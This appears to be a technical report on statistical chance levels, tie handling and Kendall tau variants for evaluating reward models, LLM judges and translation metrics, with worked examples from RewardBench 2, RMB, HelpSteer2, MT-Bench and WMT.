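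The calculation also assumes that the judge always picks exactly one of the four responses. In its own ranking tests, *IF-RewardBench* has general language models compare responses two at a time and combines the verdicts. If it did the same here and counted a tie for first place as a failure, a judge that decided each comparison by coin toss would succeed only when the correct response won all three of its comparisons. The chance level would then be 1/8, or 20 prompts, and Qwen's 47 would be far above it (own calculation).

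Malik and colleagues split the credit for ties, which keeps the chance level at 25%. When they ask a language model to rate each response from 1 to 10, it often gives several responses the same rating. If the correct response is one of t responses that share the top rating, the model gets 1/t of a point, so a two-way tie earns half a point. If the ratings were shuffled randomly among the four responses, the correct one would have the top rating with probability t/4, so the expected credit is 1/4 for any t (own calculation).

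RewardBench 2 also tries a second prompt, which shows the judge all four responses and asks for the best, and reports whichever method gives the better result. This slightly raises even a random judge's expected score. The gain is about half a percentage point on the whole benchmark if the two results are independent (own calculation), but it would be larger on a single small domain.

### Several correct answers

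Prompts in the Ties domain have more than one correct answer. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and there is no reason to prefer red to green. These answers really are equal in quality, unlike the wrong responses in the other domains.

A model gets credit for scoring every correct answer above every wrong one, and further credit if the gap between the correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between its highest- and lowest-scored correct answers. The Ties score is a weighted combination of the two, so a model that scores "red" far above "green" loses points even if it scores both above "brown".

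A 25% chance level would be wrong for either part. With k correct and m wrong answers, randomly shuffling the scores ranks every correct answer above every wrong one with probability k! × m!/(k + m)!. That probability is 1/4 for one correct and three wrong answers, but 1/120 for seven correct and three wrong.

The chance of getting the further credit depends on the model's actual scores. Suppose a prompt has three correct and two wrong answers, and a model's five scores are 2.1, 1.9, 1.8, 0.3 and −0.5. If these scores are shuffled at random among the answers, the correct answers get the three highest scores one time in ten. The gap between the lowest correct and highest wrong answer is then 1.5, which is larger than the spread of 0.3 among the correct answers, so the model gets full credit. If the scores are 3.0, 1.9, 0.8, 0.3 and −0.5, the gap is 0.5 and the spread is 2.2, so no shuffle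 earns the further credit. With equal weights for the two parts, the chance level would be 10% for the first set of scores and 5% for the second (own calculation).

No single chance level therefore works for every model. A tester has to run the shuffle test within each of the 102 prompts, compute the Ties score for each shuffle with the benchmark's own code, and use the average score as the chance level.

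This also affects the overall score, which gives all six domains equal weight. If the chance level for Ties is between 0% and 10%, random scores average between 20.8% and 22.5% on the whole benchmark (own calculation). Malik and colleagues list one reward model at 21.9% overall, which is about chance level, and another at 6.1%, which is too low for chance to explain. Both belong to a group of poor models, some of which the researchers deliberately trained on reversed preferences. A model that has learned to prefer bad responses should do worse than chance.

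### Lists of different lengths: RMB

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses lists with one winner and two to five losers. It has 2,109 lists for helpfulness and 1,677 for harmlessness. GPT-4 rated the responses on a five-point scale to determine the winners. Human annotators who compared a sample of pairs agreed with its ratings on 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs.

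A model passes a list only if it prefers the winner to every loser. A reward model that gives each response a random score passes with probability 1/(L + 1), where L is the number of losers. Language models acting as judges compare only two responses at a time, so their verdicts may not be consistent with any ranking. If each verdict were a coin toss, a judge would pass with probability 1/2^L.

| Losers | Chance level for random scores | Chance level for coin-toss verdicts |
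|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 17% | 3.1% |

The chance level for a whole set is the average of the chance levels for its lists. Putting the average number of losers into the formula gives too low a figure. If half the lists had two losers and half had five, random scores would pass 25% of them, but the formula would give 1/(3.5 + 1), or 22% (own calculation).

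The two columns can rank judges and reward models differently. On helpfulness, Llama 2 70B Chat, a judge, got 61.3% of pairs right and passed 28.9% of the lists. Tulu v2.5, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, got only 56.2% of pairs right but passed 35.5% of the lists. Across all the models Zhou and colleagues tested, judges scored 19 points lower on lists than on pairs for helpfulness and 22 points lower for harmlessness, while reward models scored 17 and 16 points lower. Part of this difference probably comes from the format. A reward model's comparisons within a list all use the same score for the winner, so its errors tend to fall on the same lists, while a judge that decides each pair separately can spread the same number of errors over more lists.

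A shuffle test on RMB should shuffle the scores once per prompt and then recompute all of that prompt's lists. The 1,677 harmlessness lists come from only 1,021 prompts, because a prompt can have several winners, each with its own list of losers. Lists from the same prompt can share responses, so treating them as independent would overstate the evidence, as it does with overlapping pairs.

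## Ratings that give two responses the same score: HelpSteer2

A rating scale ranks responses, but it often gives several of them the same score. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset that Nvidia released for training reward models, uses a five-point scale from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, a 4 means extremely helpful and fully in the spirit of the request, a 3 means mostly helpful with some room for improvement, and a 0 means not useful at all. Two mostly helpful responses both get a 3, even if one leaves more room for improvement than the other.

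The annotators also answered a question that could record a preference between two responses with the same score. Each task showed them one prompt and two responses. After rating both responses, they chose between them, with three degrees of preference in each direction ("slightly better", "better" and "much better") and a separate option for two responses too bad to compare. There was no option for "equally good", because the researchers wanted annotators to look for small differences rather than avoid choosing. *HelpSteer2-Preference* published the annotators' choices.

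### How often equal ratings hid a preference

For most pairs, three to five annotators scored which response they preferred on a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers averaged the three most similar scores and rounded the average to a whole number. They removed the 10% of pairs in which even these three scores were more than two points apart. Among the remaining pairs, response 2 had the higher helpfulness rating in 39.3% and response 1 in 33.9%, so the ratings were equal in about 27%. Annotators still preferred one response overall in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings.

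| | Overall preference | No overall preference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different ratings | 66% | 7% | 73% |
| Equal ratings | 12% | 15% | 27% |

Each cell gives a share of all pairs, calculated for this report from the percentages in the paper. About one pair in eight would count as a tie in the ratings, even though the same annotators leaned one way when they had to choose.

The 45.5% overstates how often there was a real preference. Suppose annotators see no difference between two responses and choose at random between the two "slightly better" options. Since the researchers kept the three most similar verdicts, these annotators would produce an overall preference whenever at least three of them agreed. That would happen in 25% of pairs with three annotators, 62.5% with four and 100% with five. If every pair had three annotators, they would need a real preference in at least 27% of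 the equally rated pairs to reach 45.5%. With more annotators per pair, random choices could produce the full 45.5% (own calculation).

An overall preference of 0 is not good evidence of equality either, because annotators could not choose 0. With three verdicts at most two points apart, the average rounds to 0 only if two annotators call one response slightly better and the third calls the other slightly better. Some of these pairs are probably equal in quality, but in others the majority may have noticed a small, real difference.

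So the ratings contain different kinds of ties, and nobody can tell from a pair of 3s which kind it is. This also affects training. The Nvidia researchers report that preferences inferred from differences between ratings worked comparatively poorly for training Bradley-Terry reward models.

Testing a reward model on HelpSteer2 is simple because each prompt has only two responses. The test excludes tied prompts, and a model guessing at random has a 50% chance of agreeing with the raters on each of the others. The validation set for the preference data has 352 pairs, so a model must agree with the raters on about 55% of them to beat chance at the 5% level (own calculation). Ties need more care when raters score three or more responses to a prompt, because a response that ties with one may still rank above or below another.

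### Four responses rated 5, 3, 3 and 1

Suppose a rater scores four responses on a scale from 1 to 5, giving A a 5, B and C a 3 each, and D a 1. (On HelpSteer2's scale, which starts at 0, these would be 4, 2, 2 and 0.) The reward model gives each response a different score. Only five of the six pairs are comparable, because the rater tied B and C.

The chance distribution of *D*, the number of inversions, follows from the one for complete rankings. Suppose the rater had ranked the responses A, B, C, D. The inversions in a random ranking would then include those among the five pairs with different ratings and possibly one from the pair B and C. Swapping the model's scores for B and C reverses their order but doesn't change the number of inversions among the other five pairs, because the rater placed both B and C between A and D. The pair B and C therefore adds 0 or 1 to the total with equal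 probability, independently of the other five pairs.

For a complete ranking of four, the numbers of rankings with 0 to 6 inversions are 1, 3, 5, 6, 5, 3 and 1. To remove the coin toss, we need a list that gives these numbers when added to a copy of itself shifted by one place. The list starts with 1, and each later entry is the corresponding number minus the previous entry: 3 − 1 = 2, 5 − 2 = 3, 6 − 3 = 3, 5 − 3 = 2 and 3 − 2 = 1.

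| *D* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct outcomes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Probability of this many or fewer | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.917 | 1 | |

Each outcome stands for two of the 24 assignments, which differ only in that B and C swap scores. The mean is 2.5. A perfect match now has p = 1/12, or 0.083, instead of 1/24, so no reward model can pass a 5% test on this prompt.

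The model from the earlier examples ranks the responses C, A, B, D. It inverts only A and C, so *D* = 1 and p = 3/12 = 0.25.

### Comparing with the wrong mean

A common mistake is to count inversions only among the comparable pairs and then compare the total with n(n − 1)/4, the mean for a complete ranking. For four responses that mean is 3, but when two of them tie, a random model averages only 2.5 inversions because the tied pair can't add one. The random model therefore appears better than chance by half an inversion on each such prompt.

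On 100 prompts with this pattern of ratings, a random model makes about 250 inversions. A tester who uses the mean of 300 and standard deviation of 14.7 for ratings without ties would get z = −3.4 and conclude that the model agrees with the rater. At a 5% threshold, about 97% of random models would pass this test (own calculation).

The formula 1 − 4*D*/(n(n − 1)) can introduce the same mistake. It equals tau only when there are no ties, because it counts each tied pair as concordant. The next table gives the correct values for every pattern of ties among four responses, and the average "tau" this formula would give a random model (own calculation).

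| Ratings, for example | Comparable pairs | Mean of *D* | Variance of *D* | p for a perfect match | False "tau" of a random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3, 1 | 6 | 3 | 2.17 | 0.042 | 0 |
| 5, 3, 3, 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.92 | 0.083 | 0.17 |
| 5, 5, 3, 3 | 4 | 2 | 1.67 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 5, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The distribution of inversions under random ranking depends only on the sizes of the tied groups, so it is the same for ratings of 5, 5, 3, 1 as for 5, 3, 3, 1. It is also the same for one response rated above three tied ones as for one correct response out of four in RewardBench 2. In that case, a tester who expects 3 inversions instead of 1.5 would give a random model an average tau of 0.5.

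Real data mix these patterns, and the means and variances of different prompts add up as before. Suppose 20 prompts have no ties, 20 have one tied pair and 10 have two tied pairs. The number of inversions expected by chance is 60 + 50 + 20 = 130, with a standard deviation of 9.9. A model with 112 inversions is 1.8 standard deviations better than chance, with a one-sided p of 0.035. Treating every prompt as untied would raise the expected number to 150 and make the same result look much stronger, at 3.7 standard deviations (own calculation).

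### The variance with ties

*Cumulant Generating Function and Tail Probability Approximations for Kendall's Score*, a 1994 manuscript by Valz, McLeod and Thompson, gives the variance for any number of ties. It uses Kendall's score S, the number of concordant pairs minus the number of inversions. When only the rater has ties,

variance of S = [n(n − 1)(2n + 5) − the sum of t(t − 1)(2t + 5)]/18,

where the sum runs over the tied groups and t is the number of responses in a group. An untied response is a group of one and contributes nothing.

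The subtraction follows from the argument about B and C. Valz and colleagues credit the general version to a 1972 paper by Robillard. The score for a complete ranking is the tied score plus an independent score for the order within each tied group, so the variance of the tied score is the variance for the complete ranking minus the variances of the within-group scores. For ratings of 5, 3, 3 and 1, the variance is (156 − 18)/18 = 7.67. If the model has no ties, S = M − 2*D*, where M is the number of comparable pairs, so the variance of *D* is a quarter of this, or 1.92.

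Models can tie responses as well, especially language models that act as judges and give whole-number ratings. Write n₂ for n(n − 1) and n₃ for n(n − 1)(n − 2). Let U₂ be the sum of t(t − 1) over the rater's tied groups and U₃ the sum of t(t − 1)(t − 2), and let V₂ and V₃ be the same sums for the model's tied groups. For three or more responses,

variance of S = (n₃ − U₃)(n₃ − V₃)/(9n₃) + (n₂ − U₂)(n₂ − V₂)/(2n₂).

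Suppose a judge's ratings of the four responses are 8, 6, 6 and 3 in some order. Then n₂ is 12, n₃ is 24, U₂ and V₂ are both 2, and U₃ and V₃ are both 0, because no three responses share a score. The variance is 24 × 24/216 + 10 × 10/24 = 6.83, slightly less than the 7.67 for a model without ties.

### When the normal approximation fails

A perfect match on ratings of 5, 3, 3 and 1 gives S = 5. Dividing by the standard deviation of 2.77 gives z = 1.8, for which the normal approximation gives p = 0.035. The exact p-value is 0.083, so the approximation makes an insignificant result look significant. S moves in steps of 2 when only one side has ties, so the usual continuity correction subtracts 1 from a positive score. This raises the normal p-value to 0.074, much closer to the exact value (own calculation).

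The correction works less well when both sides have ties. For the judge with ratings 8, 6, 6 and 3, the 12 distinct assignments give these scores (own calculation).

| S | −5 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The gaps are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so no single correction fits them all. Valz and colleagues describe the same problem in longer rankings. The spacing is most irregular in the tails, where significance tests need accuracy, and a smooth curve cannot follow the distribution's jagged outline. No continuity correction worked very well in one example with ten items, where one ranking had tied groups of 3, 4 and 3 and the other had groups of 2, 3, 3 and 2. Curves that also match the skewness and kurtosis helped little when ties were extensive, and Valz and colleagues suggest enumerating the exact distribution instead.

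They also prove that S approaches a normal distribution as rankings get longer, as long as no tied group in either ranking grows to include nearly all the items. This helps little when each ranking has only four responses. In reward-model tests, adding up S over many prompts is usually what makes the normal distribution usable, provided that the mean and variance allow for the ties. With few prompts, or many prompts on which nearly all ratings are equal, the shuffle test is safer. It needs no variance formula or continuity correction.

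### Tau-a, tau-b and gamma

The three common coefficients each divide S by a different quantity. N is the total number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2.

- Tau-a divides S by N.
- Tau-b divides S by √((N − T)(N − V)), where T is the number of pairs that the rater ties and V the number that the model ties.
- Gamma, which the statisticians Leo Goodman and William Kruskal introduced in 1954, divides S by the number of pairs that both sides put in a definite order.

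When the ratings are 5, 3, 3 and 1 and the model gives no ties, the divisors are 6, √(5 × 6) = 5.48 and 5. The last two columns are for a model that ranks the responses C, A, B, D, which gives four concordant pairs and one inversion (own calculation).

| Coefficient | Highest possible value | Standard deviation under chance | Value for C, A, B, D | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
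| Tau-b | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Gamma | 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

All three have a mean of 0 under chance. On this prompt they differ only by a constant factor, so the p-value is the same whichever one is used. A gamma of 0.60 and a tau-a of 0.50 are equally strong evidence of agreement here, even though 0.60 is the larger number.

The same gamma can also come with different amounts of evidence. A gamma of 1 has p = 1/24 if the rater gave all four responses different ratings, 1/12 if two responses tied, and 1/4 if three did. Tau-a reflects this difference because its maximum falls from 1 to 0.83 to 0.5 across these cases.

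Gamma has another problem when both the rater and the judge give ties, because its divisor then changes from shuffle to shuffle. Suppose a rater puts A above B and C, which tie, and a judge gives one response a high score and the other two the same low score. If A gets the high score, both comparable pairs are concordant and gamma is 1. If B gets it, the judge ranks B above A and ties A with C, so only one pair counts and gamma is −1. Gamma is also −1 if C gets it. The chance level is therefore (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.33, not 0. Tau-a and tau-b still have a chance level of 0 because their divisors stay fixed (own calculation).

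Testers who drop every pair that either the rater or the reward model ties, and report accuracy on the rest, are in effect using gamma. In this example, random scores would average 33% accuracy per prompt, not 50%. This problem doesn't occur if only the rater has ties.

When a rater gives every response the same rating, S is always 0. Tau-a is also 0, but tau-b and gamma are undefined because they divide 0 by 0. A tester who averages tau-b over prompts has to decide whether to skip such prompts or count them as zeros, and should apply the same rule in every shuffle.

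### Equal, or in an order that nobody recorded?

Kendall gave two possible causes of ties. The objects may really be indistinguishable, or the observer may be "unable to discern such differences as exist" (quoted in Urbano and Marrero, 2017, *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*). *Quantifying Uncertainty due to Ties in Rank Correlation Coefficients* (Tsatsanis, 2025) gives an example of each. Two pole vaulters who clear the same height deserve the same place. When a search engine gives two documents the same relevance score, however, one probably interests the user more, but the scores don't show which.

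Urbano and Marrero explain that Kendall's two coefficients serve different purposes. Tau-a measures an observer's accuracy against a true order without ties. An observer who ties two items gets no credit or penalty for that pair, but the pair stays in the divisor because the observer should have been able to order it. Tau-b measures agreement between two observers when no true order is available. If one observer ties a pair, the other has no ordering to agree with, so the pair doesn't count toward the first observer's factor in the divisor.

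Reward-model tests usually reverse the roles in the tau-a case. The reference is the human rating, which has ties, and the observer is the reward model, which has none. The calculation is the same because tau-a is symmetric.

Tau-a is useful when tied responses have an order that the ratings didn't record, because it equals the average of tau over all possible ways of breaking the ties. Urbano and Marrero trace this interpretation to a 1940 paper by Max Woodbury. In their example, an observer ties three of six items. The six ways of ordering those three give tau values of 0.6, 0.467, 0.467, 0.333, 0.333 and 0.2. Their average is 0.4, which is the tau-a of the tied ranking.

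Suppose responses A, B, C and D are rated 5, 3, 3 and 1, and the model ranks them C, A, B, D. If the rater actually preferred B to C despite scoring them equally, the model's ranking has two inversions and tau is 1/3. If the rater preferred C, it has one inversion and tau is 2/3. Tau-a is 0.5, halfway between these values.

These two values are also the bounds on what tau could have been. When only the rater has ties, tau is highest if the hidden order always matches the model's and lowest if it is always the opposite, so the bounds are (S + T)/N and (S − T)/N, where T is the number of tied pairs. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Tsatsanis provides an algorithm for the harder case in which both sides have ties. In one of his examples with five items, tau-a is 0.5 and tau-b is 0.714, but tau can range from 0 to 1 depending on how the ties are broken.

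Bounds can be very wide on rating data. Suppose a reward model correctly orders 70% of the HelpSteer2 pairs with different ratings. Those are 73% of all pairs, so the model is right on at least 51% of all pairs. If raters actually had a preference in every equally rated pair, the model's accuracy on all pairs could be anywhere from 51% to 78%, and tau anywhere from 0.02 to 0.56, with a tau-a of 0.29 in the middle (own calculation). These bounds show which values are possible, but not how likely they are. The lower end assumes that the model gets every equally rated pair wrong, which is very unlikely for a model that does well on the other pairs.

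Tsatsanis's main warning is about claims of strong agreement, so it carries less weight against a claim of better-than-chance agreement. Of 250,000 simulated pairs of rankings, 9,100 had a tau-b of at least 0.9, a common threshold for strong correlation in search-engine research. For 82% of those, the lower bound was below 0.9, and he calls them potential false positives. But a tau of 0.8 would still be far above chance in a ranking of reasonable length. The 82% also depends on an artificial mix of rankings, because the simulation varied the share of tied items evenly from none to all.

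Asking the rater again is a better remedy than bounds. Annotators' answers to HelpSteer2's second question give an order for 12% of all pairs that the ratings left tied, so a tester can check the model on those pairs directly. The model will probably do worse on them than on the others, since annotators found the responses similar enough to give them the same rating.

**If tied responses are equal**, there is no hidden order to average over, and it makes no sense to require the model to reproduce one. This is the usual argument for tau-b, which is a compromise because it removes the tied pair from the rater's half of the divisor but leaves it in the model's half. A model that gives B and C different scores can therefore reach only 0.91, while a model that ties exactly the same responses as the rater can reach 1. Gamma removes the pair from both halves and is easier to justify if the tester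 doesn't care how a model scores equal responses.

Kendall's two cases don't really cover this one, which Urbano and Marrero describe as a third scenario and leave to future work. They suggest that if two items are truly equal, ordering them either way should count as an error. Almost every reward model would fail that standard because continuous scores are hardly ever identical. Crediting a model for predicting ties therefore requires a rule about which score differences are small enough to ignore. Urbano and Marrero point out that under such a rule, A may tie with B and B with C while A and C are too far apart to tie, so the ties no longer form separate groups.

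Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, draw a parallel distinction for rank-biased overlap, a measure that compares search results and gives more weight to the top of the list. They define one version for ties that mean equality, in which all tied items share the same rank, and two for ties that mean uncertainty, modelled on tau-a and tau-b. The tau-a version averages over all ways of breaking the ties, and the tau-b version also corrects for the information lost to ties. They recommend deciding what a tie means before choosing a version.

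That decision is hard to make in general for human ratings of chatbot responses, since HelpSteer2 probably contains both kinds of tie. Tau-a suits a tester who believes that careful raters could have ordered nearly every pair, while tau-b suits one who treats the rater as just another observer whose ranking isn't assumed to be the true order. Many people will report tau-b without having chosen it because, as Tsatsanis notes, common statistical software provides that version.

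### Why not break the ties once at random?

Some people avoid these decisions by putting tied items in a random order and computing ordinary tau. Corsi and Urbano advise against this because it adds noise for no benefit, since the average over all possible orders can be computed directly.

On a short ranking, breaking ties at random can decide whether the result is significant. Suppose a model gets all five comparable pairs right on ratings of 5, 3, 3 and 1. The correct p-value is 0.083. If the random order of the two responses rated 3 happens to match the model's, the match looks perfect and p is 0.042. Otherwise, the model has one inversion and p is 0.17. A random model still passes the test no more than 5% of the time, but only if the tester breaks the ties once and accepts the outcome. Someone who tries several random orders and reports the best one will get too many false positives (own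 calculation).

A fixed rule, such as leaving tied items in the order of the data file, can be worse. If both rankings use the rule, items tied in both get the same order and count as agreement. If a rater gives all four responses a 3 and a judge gives them all a 7, neither has expressed a preference, but sorting by file order makes the two rankings identical and tau is 1. Corsi and Urbano found this inflation in real search-engine rankings, where many systems had tied a quarter or more of their documents.

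Random tie-breaking has little effect on long rankings with small tied groups. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) compared language models' rankings of homeless households by vulnerability with rankings from the questionnaire scores that housing services use. Many households had the same score, so the researchers broke the ties at random ten times. The Spearman correlation between any two of the resulting rankings was above 0.98. The lists had between 325 and 698 households, and moving a household a few places within its tied group hardly changes a list of that length. Four responses form only six pairs, so a single tied pair is a sixth of the evidence.

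## Judgements that allow a tie: MT-Bench and machine-translation metrics

HelpSteer2's annotators had to choose between two responses even when they saw no difference. Many other projects let the rater answer "tie". A model can then agree with the rater by also calling a tie, and an agreement rate that counts these matches has a different chance level from one that leaves ties out.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports both kinds of rate. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers two at a time and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 and an early Claude model also compared answers. These models are long out of date, but the paper's vote counts show what each rate leaves out. The next table gives the results without the follow-ups.

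| Comparison | Agreement with ties | Votes | Agreement without ties | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a person | 66% | 1,343 | 85% | 859 |
| GPT-4 with a person, from separate 1-to-10 ratings | 60% | 1,280 | 85% | 739 |
| Claude with a person | 54% | 1,341 | 85% | 648 |
| Two people | 63% | 721 | 81% | 479 |

Zheng and colleagues give a random baseline of 33% for the agreement rates with ties and 50% for those without. On the follow-up questions, GPT-4 again agreed with human raters 66% of the time with ties and 85% without, while two people agreed with each other 67% and 82% of the time.

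### Why 66% and 85% are not comparable

GPT-4 and the person agreed on 66% of 1,343 votes, or about 886. On the 859 votes where both chose a winner, they agreed 85% of the time, or about 730 times. The other 156 agreements must be votes that both called a tie. They chose opposite winners on 129 votes, and only one of them called a tie on the remaining 328 (own calculation, accurate to within about ten votes because the percentages are rounded). Most of the disagreements were therefore about whether to call a tie, and the 85% rate excludes all of those.

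Subtracting the baselines doesn't make the rates comparable. GPT-4 is 33 points above the baseline and Claude is 21 points above it when ties are included, but both are 35 points above it when ties are excluded. The two rates are equal without ties because Claude called many more ties than GPT-4, and every tie removes a vote from the calculation.

A "tie" also meant different things for people and models. The voting page asked people to use the tie button sparingly. Each model judged every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the researchers counted a win only if the model chose the same answer both times, and a tie otherwise. In a separate test on pairs of very similar answers, Claude favoured the first answer 75% of the time, so many of its ties probably came from position bias.

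### The chance level with ties

Suppose raters call a tie on a share h of the pairs and the model on a share m, and the model's verdicts have nothing to do with the raters'. Both call a tie on a share hm of the pairs. Both choose a winner on a share (1 − h)(1 − m), and they choose the same winner half the time. The chance level of three-way accuracy, the share of pairs with the same verdict out of "first better", "second better" and "tie", is therefore

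hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)/2.

If raters tie a quarter of the pairs, a model that never ties has a chance level of 0.75/2 = 0.375. It can't score above 0.75, because it gets every tied pair wrong. A model that also ties a quarter of the pairs has a chance level of 0.0625 + 0.5625/2 = 0.344 and could reach 1.

| Share of pairs that raters tie | Model never ties | Model ties as often as raters | Model always ties |
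|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 41.5% | 10% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 34.4% | 25% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 53% | 23.5% | 39.1% | 53% |

The third row follows from the formula, which can also be written as 1/3 + 1.5(h − 1/3)(m − 1/3). The chance level is therefore exactly one third only if the raters or the model tie exactly a third of the pairs (own calculation). The 33% for MT-Bench assumes a judge that does this by picking each of the three verdicts with equal probability. It is the right baseline for that judge but only roughly right for others.

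The last column shows the score of a judge that always answers "tie". It is right on a share h of the pairs, while a judge that always picks a winner at random is right on (1 − h)/2. Always answering "tie" scores higher when h is above one third, and any mixture of the two strategies scores somewhere in between. On data with many ties, a model can therefore score well above its own chance level and still do worse than always answering "tie".

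The judging procedure also affects m. Suppose a judge picks a winner by coin toss each time it sees a pair, and a win counts only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders. Half the pairs then end in ties, and if raters tie a quarter of the pairs, the judge would agree with them 31% of the time by chance (own calculation).

### Which shuffle produces this baseline

With two responses per prompt, shuffling the scores within each prompt gives a different baseline from the formula. Swapping two scores reverses the model's preference but leaves a tie as a tie, so matching ties still match after every shuffle. For GPT-4 on MT-Bench, the baseline would be (156 + 859/2)/1,343, or 44%, compared with about 35% from the formula. Shuffling within prompts tests only whether the judge picks the right winner. To also test whether it can recognise a tie, the verdicts have to be shuffled among the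 pairs.

With three or more responses per prompt, shuffling within a prompt moves ties from one pair to another, and the formula gives the exact mean if h and m are that prompt's own shares. Averaging these means over prompts can give a different result from applying the formula to the overall shares. If a judge calls more ties on the prompts where raters do, the average is higher by 1.5 times the covariance of h and m across prompts (own calculation).

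### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, subtracts the chance level and rescales what is left:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance level)/(1 − chance level).

Kappa's chance level is the mean agreement when one side's verdicts are shuffled among the pairs, so it depends on how often each side gives each verdict. It equals the value from the formula above if neither side favours the first or second response. An uninformed judge has a kappa of 0 on average, however many ties it calls, but the maximum kappa still depends on the ties. If raters tie a quarter of the pairs, a model that never ties can't exceed (0.75 − 0.375)/0.625 = 0.6.

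Zheng and colleagues don't report kappa or the share of ties, but their vote counts are enough to estimate both. They also had models judge about 3,000 votes from the Chatbot Arena website. GPT-4 agreed with visitors on 64% of all 3,066 votes and on 87% of the 1,944 where neither called a tie, which implies that both called a tie on about 271. The visitors' ties and GPT-4's ties therefore add up to 3,066 − 1,944 + 271 = 1,393, so their two shares of ties sum to 45%. Repeating this for every pair among the visitors and three models gives each one's share, which is about 26% for visitors.

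| Judge | Ties | Agreement with ties | Chance level | Kappa | Agreement without ties | Visitor's preferred response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 19% | 64% | 35% | 0.45 | 87% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 54% | 33% | 0.31 | 83% | 58% |
| Claude | 38% | 53% | 33% | 0.30 | 84% | 55% |

The two agreement columns come from the paper, and the others were calculated for this report. The last column shows how often the judge chose the same winner as the visitor, counting only votes where the visitor picked one. The three judges' agreement rates are within four points of each other when ties are left out, but GPT-4 chose the visitor's preferred answer far more often than the other two. Using 33% as the baseline causes little error here because the true chance levels happen to be close to it.

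Kappa on the first MT-Bench questions is about 0.48 between GPT-4 and a person and 0.43 between two people (own calculation). The votes are far from independent, because several people judged the same question and each answer appears in several pairs. But even if the 1,343 votes were equivalent to only about 134 independent ones, 66% agreement would be more than seven standard deviations above chance.

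To estimate how well GPT-4 could do, Zheng and colleagues compared each person's vote with the majority vote on the same question, and found 81% agreement with ties and 90% without. Each person's vote counts towards the majority, which raises the agreement. If three people toss coins to choose between two responses, all three agree a quarter of the time, and otherwise two of the three match the majority. Their average agreement with the majority is 1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 75%, not 50% (own calculation). The 81% and 90% are upper limits for those particular votes, and new voters would probably agree with the majority less often.

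More recent judges don't necessarily call ties as people do. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) had GPT-4.1 judge single-turn Chatbot Arena conversations, and it called a tie on only 4.25% of them. It chose the response the person preferred 2,298 times and the one the person rejected 1,102 times. A second method, which scores responses by the key facts they contain, chose the preferred response 1,862 times and the rejected one 817 times. GPT-4.1 had more of both, mainly because it nearly always picked a winner. When both the person and the method chose a winner, they agreed 68% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 70% for the fact-based method (own calculation).

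### How translation researchers counted ties

Researchers in machine translation have argued about ties for longer. An automatic metric scores each translation, much as a reward model scores each response, and researchers compare the scores with human ratings. The Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a yearly contest for such metrics for over a decade, and its organisers have changed their version of Kendall tau several times. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) compares these versions on the 2022 data.

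Ties are common in that data. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation, and its score was the sum of the error weights, so two translations without errors tie. In English-to-German, about 15 systems translated each sentence. Among pairs of translations of the same sentence, 53% had tied scores, including the 40% of pairs in which neither translation had an error.

The table shows what each version adds to the numerator for a pair with a tie. A pair with an entry of 0 still counts in the denominator.

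| Version | Only the rater ties | Only the metric ties | Both tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WMT 2010–2012 and 2017–2020 | left out | −1 | left out |
| WMT 2013 | left out | left out | left out |
| WMT 2014–2016 | left out | 0 | left out |
| Three-way accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The tau versions and three-way accuracy both add 1 for a concordant pair, but for an inversion the tau versions add −1 and three-way accuracy adds 0. In 2021 and 2022 the organisers used tau-b. The 2013 version of tau is the same statistic as gamma.

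The 2010 version of tau has a chance level below 0 for metrics that tie pairs the rater orders, although Deutsch and colleagues describe 0 as the chance level of every version. Its divisor is the number of pairs that the rater orders. At chance, concordant pairs and inversions cancel out on average, leaving only the penalty for ties, so a metric that ties a share m of these pairs has a chance level of −m (own calculation). MaTESe, a metric that predicts individual translation errors, tied 72% of the English-to-German pairs and scored −0.459. If its ties were spread evenly over the sentences, chance would be roughly −0.7, so its score would be better than chance even though it looks like strong disagreement with the raters.

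### How a metric could game the versions of tau

Under the 2010 version, breaking every tie at random raises a metric's correlation, because half of the broken ties become concordant and the other half are penalized no more than before. When Deutsch and colleagues tried this, MaTESe's correlation rose from −0.459 to about 0.15. COMET-22, which has finely graded scores and few ties, gained only about 0.005.

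The 2013 version rewards the opposite trick. A metric can tie the pairs it is unsure about, and they disappear from the calculation.

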